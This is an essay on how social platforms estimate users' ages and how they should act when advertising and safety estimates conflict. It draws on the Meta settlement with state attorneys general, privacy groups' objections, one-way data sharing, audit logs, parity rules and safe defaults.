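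A company can fix the problem by using the lowest credible age to decide what a user may receive and the highest to decide which minors the user may contact. The man would then stop getting personalised ads and be unable to message 14-year-olds he doesn't know.

Acting on the most cautious estimate will restrict some real teenagers. Suppose 500 of 100,000 accounts with a stated age of 15 belong to adults. A model recognises 80% of those adults but mistakes 5% of the real fifteen-year-olds for adults. It flags 400 adults and 4,975 teenagers, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts belong to adults. Deleting them all would be indefensible. It makes sense to prevent them from starting conversations with young strangers, while leaving their existing friendships alone, if missing one adult is more than about 12 times as bad as limiting one teenager in this way.

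The flagged teenagers would then need to prove that they are young, and age checks are poor at that. Rescorla and Cooper point out that no method except a minor's government ID can definitively establish that someone is under 18. They see no harm in this, because New York's rules give everyone a minor's feed by default. That is right for feeds, but not for messages, where an adult posing as a minor wants to be treated as one. A parent whose own identity the company has checked could vouch for a fifteen-year-old without an ID, though some teenagers have no parent willing to do so.

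### Privacy and expression

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects to estimating every user's age, as the Meta settlement requires, because it says this threatens anonymity for adults and minors. It also objects to what happens after the estimate. Kate Ruane of CDT told Gioino that giving families more choices is beneficial, but that the settlement subjects all users to invasive checks and limits all children's access "regardless of their individual needs".

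EFF's examples show that a protection can harm a minor. Meta has used its restricted-goods standard to justify removing information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity standard inconsistently to posts about breast cancer awareness. Teenagers use social media for research and activism, and some have jobs that leave them free only at odd hours. To loosen the limits, a teenager must link the account to a parent's. The parent can then see the usernames of the teenager's contacts and gets notices about repeated searches related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Most parents would use this information well, but a gay teenager with hostile parents could be in danger.

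Officials and some privacy groups have answers to part of this. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, says the age framework won't require users to submit government identification or other sensitive information. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, welcomes the settlement's limits on data and its yearly audits. EPIC supports age checks that collect little data and delete it promptly, because it thinks online services sometimes need to treat children and adults differently.

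A service may promise not to demand an ID from everyone, but an adult whom the face scan rejects may have no convenient way to win an appeal without showing one. Estimating age from behaviour avoids documents but requires analysing every user's activity. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* criticises Meta's approach as large-scale profiling that sidesteps dedicated age checks.

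Another criticism, listed in Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), is that some of the settlement's changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. Meta agreed to the changes, so no court has had to decide.

Much of EFF's objection is to estimating age at all, so it applies whichever estimate governs. A company that already holds two estimates needs no new data to act on the more protective one, but the conflict rule still matters indirectly, because more false alarms mean more adults have to prove their age. The objection to restricting teenagers' reading bears directly on the rule. If a filter keeps a sixteen-year-old from useful medical information, the benefit of applying it to minors shrinks and may disappear. A company should then either leave medical information out of the filter or require more certainty that a user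 is a minor before filtering it than before switching off personalised ads.

### Data that may flow only one way

Data-protection law generally limits what a company may do with data it collected for another reason. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes they specified when collecting it. American regulators have punished similar reuse as deception. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million over claims that it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and then used them to target ads.

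The principle is easy to apply when a company wants to use age-check data for marketing. If a woman uploads her passport to prove that she is 18, the company shouldn't use her date of birth to send her a birthday offer. The Meta judgment forbids using data on under-13s for ad targeting, marketing or optimising algorithms.

Using advertising data for protection is harder to justify, because strictly it is also a second purpose. Someone who accepted tracking in return for a free service didn't agree that their browsing could be used to restrict their access to parts of it. The best defence of this use is that, under European law, whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one depends partly on the consequences for the person. Turning off targeted ads for a probable child has mild consequences and serves the child's interests.

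| Rule | Sixteen-year-old who claims to be 21 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | May keep getting personalised ads after the safety team identifies them | Wastes the evidence on both sides |
| One-way sharing | Either team's evidence can switch the ads off | The advertising system may work out who the minors are |
| Full sharing | Same, but advertisers could also benefit from the age estimate | Safety data becomes marketing data |

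One-way sharing is the best of these, but it needs two limits and an exception that still lets the protective side send the instruction to stop personalising ads.

However, the instruction to turn off personalised ads can reveal which accounts are likely to belong to minors. Suppose a safety classifier flags 70 minors and 60 adults and sends the ad server all 130 accounts. More than half belong to minors, so the list is a better way to find teenagers than Google's "unknown" group may have been. If the company adds 200 adults who turned off personalised ads themselves, the minors' share falls to 21%. The company should also forbid advertisers from targeting or excluding the group.

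A one-way rule also needs a limit on what counts as protection. An advertising profile that suggests someone is in despair could lead to a helpline message or a police visit. People who tolerate the message may reasonably object to the visit, so the rule should list the actions that advertising data may trigger.

A company's internal rules don't bind the government. EFF warns that the settlement doesn't stop states from using the data for other law enforcement, such as criminal investigations of abortions or gender-affirming care. Deleting the data is the only reliable safeguard, because nobody can subpoena data the company no longer has.

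### Reasons not to know

If every estimate creates a duty, a company can avoid duties by not making estimates. Nebraska counts inferred ages as knowledge and bans targeted ads to known minors, so labelling a user "17" for advertising creates liability and earns the company nothing. Labelling adults still earns money, so the company's cheapest response is to keep labelling them and stop labelling anyone else. The unlabelled users would then form another group like Google's "unknown" one.

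A company can also make its models vaguer. An advertising system that groups people by interest in exam revision and first cars can reach teenagers without estimating anyone's age. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that laws about stored data keep failing to cover this kind of group prediction. The advocacy group wants protection to depend on what a system does rather than on what the company claims to know about a particular child. If a system's outputs disproportionately reach minors, the company would have to show that it isn't using prohibited practices on them.

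Outsiders could test that without seeing any internal estimate. They could recruit 1,000 families, open accounts for their teenagers using adult birth dates, and count how many get personalised ads. A company with no age model would do badly on this test. It would also do badly under caps on missed cases, like those in the Meta judgment, because it would miss every minor who lies about their age. Measuring results therefore removes most of the benefit of not knowing users' ages. But it also rewards overprotection, so the testers should recruit young adults as well.

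COPPA has sometimes discouraged companies from looking for children, because it makes it harder to train a model that detects them. To reduce this problem, the FTC said in a February 2026 policy statement that it would not take action under COPPA against general-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine users' ages, if they use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly and meet other conditions.

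The states went further for Meta. According to ComplexDiscovery, 51 attorneys general released Meta from past, present and future claims under COPPA and similar state laws over children's data that it keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes under-13s. The release doesn't cover data that Meta uses for ad targeting, marketing or algorithmic optimisation. In return, Meta agreed to build its under-13 detection model, though that obligation depends on both the release and the FTC's continued application of its policy statement.

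This was a reasonable trade, since the states could hardly demand a model and then sue Meta for training it. But the duty is fragile because the FTC, which didn't join the settlement, could end it by withdrawing its statement. The FTC also remains free to sue. Most of Meta's obligations expire after ten years, while the release applies "fully, finally, and forever", according to the agreement as quoted by TechCrunch. The release covers only Meta and related companies and people, so a smaller platform that builds the same model from the same kind of data can't rely on it and has more reason than Meta to avoid looking.

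### Audits, logs and parity rules

The Center for Digital Democracy points out that much of the Meta settlement depends on systems that Meta runs "with a commercial interest in the answer", and it wants outsiders to have real access to them. The settlement partly provides this by letting its auditor see raw data, internal documents and communications relevant to how Meta carries out the terms. But ComplexDiscovery reports that the auditor's work ends 120 days after the fifth final report. The yearly tests of individual age-check methods should continue for the full ten years.

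An auditor can find an ignored estimate only if a record of it survives, such as an entry in a decision log. For the example account, the entry might read "protective model 60%, advertising model 20%, threshold 10%, personalised ads off". If the log showed the same scores but no action, the auditor could ask why. Such a log would have made it much easier to establish whether TikTok acted on its age classes.

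A log of suspected minors is also sensitive, so it should contain scores and actions but no photos or messages, and only the auditors should be able to link an entry to a person. Companies are unlikely to keep good logs voluntarily. ComplexDiscovery notes that people suing Meta in other cases may be able to obtain the records the company creates for the auditor, and that the settlement contains no general order to keep them. A regulator that wants logs will have to require them. Even then, the logs won't include estimates that the company chose not to make.

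Under a parity rule, a company may use an estimate to make money only if it also uses that estimate to protect people. If an unnamed Meta executive was right that the company freely used children's data for profit but not to find their accounts, Meta would have broken this rule.

Under a strict parity rule, any sign of youth that the company profits from would trigger protection by itself. Suppose an advertiser buys access to 1,000 people interested in exam revision, and a sample shows that 30% are minors. Protecting all of them would restrict about 700 adults, many of them university students. That brings back the false alarms of the most-protective-wins rule. A looser rule would require the company to give the safety model the same information, to weigh with everything else. The looser rule is better, as long as someone checks that the safety model uses the information.

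Some advertising models contain no explicit age estimate and only learn which accounts click on which ads. An auditor could still test whether such a model's outputs contain information about age by training a simple classifier to predict confirmed ages from them. If the classifier predicts age much better than the company's safety model does, the company is earning money from evidence that it isn't using to protect anyone.

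Companies could evade a parity rule by deleting the estimate they profit from. They would lose revenue by doing so, which makes evasion less attractive than under a rule that only created duties, and they could no longer use that estimate to target children. The children would still lack protection from other harms, so parity works best alongside a cap on missed cases.

### Safe defaults for everyone

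Many of these conflicts disappear if everybody starts with the safer setting. If personalised ads are off until a user asks for them, a company doesn't need to work out which users are 17 to protect them from those ads. It then has no conflict to settle for most accounts, and no reason to avoid learning anyone's age.

EPIC has drafted a model law along these lines. By default, a platform could shape any user's feed only with data about preferences the user has expressed. Adults could choose a feed that draws on more of their data. EPIC criticises the Meta settlement because teenagers get the non-personalised feed only if they turn it on. EFF opposes imposed limits, but it also thinks people of all ages should have access to chronological feeds and time limits that they control. Meta will let adults adopt some of the new controls, such as reminders about daily use, one at a time, but Fortune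 (2026) reports that they won't be able to opt into the full set of teenagers' settings.

A universal default gives every adult a false alarm. If 10% of users are minors, there are nine adults for every minor, so the default is better than protecting nobody only if missing a minor is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if adults can turn the default off with one click, provided that minors don't all turn it off too. It is much harder to meet for the settlement's two-hour limit, and few people would accept a law that shut every adult out of Instagram at midnight.

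A safe default can also deal with the adult who claims to be 15. If strangers can't message anyone who hasn't agreed to hear from them, his age doesn't matter until a child accepts his request. But this default also makes it harder for journalists, small sellers and old school friends to reach people.

The company needs an age estimate again when someone asks to leave the default. Suppose that out of 900 adults and 100 minors who gave adult birth dates, 20% of the adults and half of the minors ask for a personalised feed. The company now has to check 230 people instead of 1,000, which greatly improves privacy. But 22% of those 230 are minors, compared with 10% of the whole group, and these minors are the most eager to get past the check.

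Safe defaults also reduce revenue for companies that depend on advertising, because people tend to leave settings alone and many adults who would have tolerated personalised ads will never turn them on. Some adults will also miss features they would have liked. And defaults can't replace every estimate. A site that shows pornography to adults still has to keep children out, and COPPA's rules still depend on whether a user is under 13.

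Requiring proof of adulthood for personalisation would also give platforms a reason to keep asking users to take age checks, because they would earn more whenever someone passed. The Australian platforms that invited self-declared children to take a check may have had a similar motive, since they kept each user who passed. A regulator could limit this by letting users start a check only from their settings, restricting how often they may repeat it, and requiring stronger proof from anyone who has previously given an age under 18.
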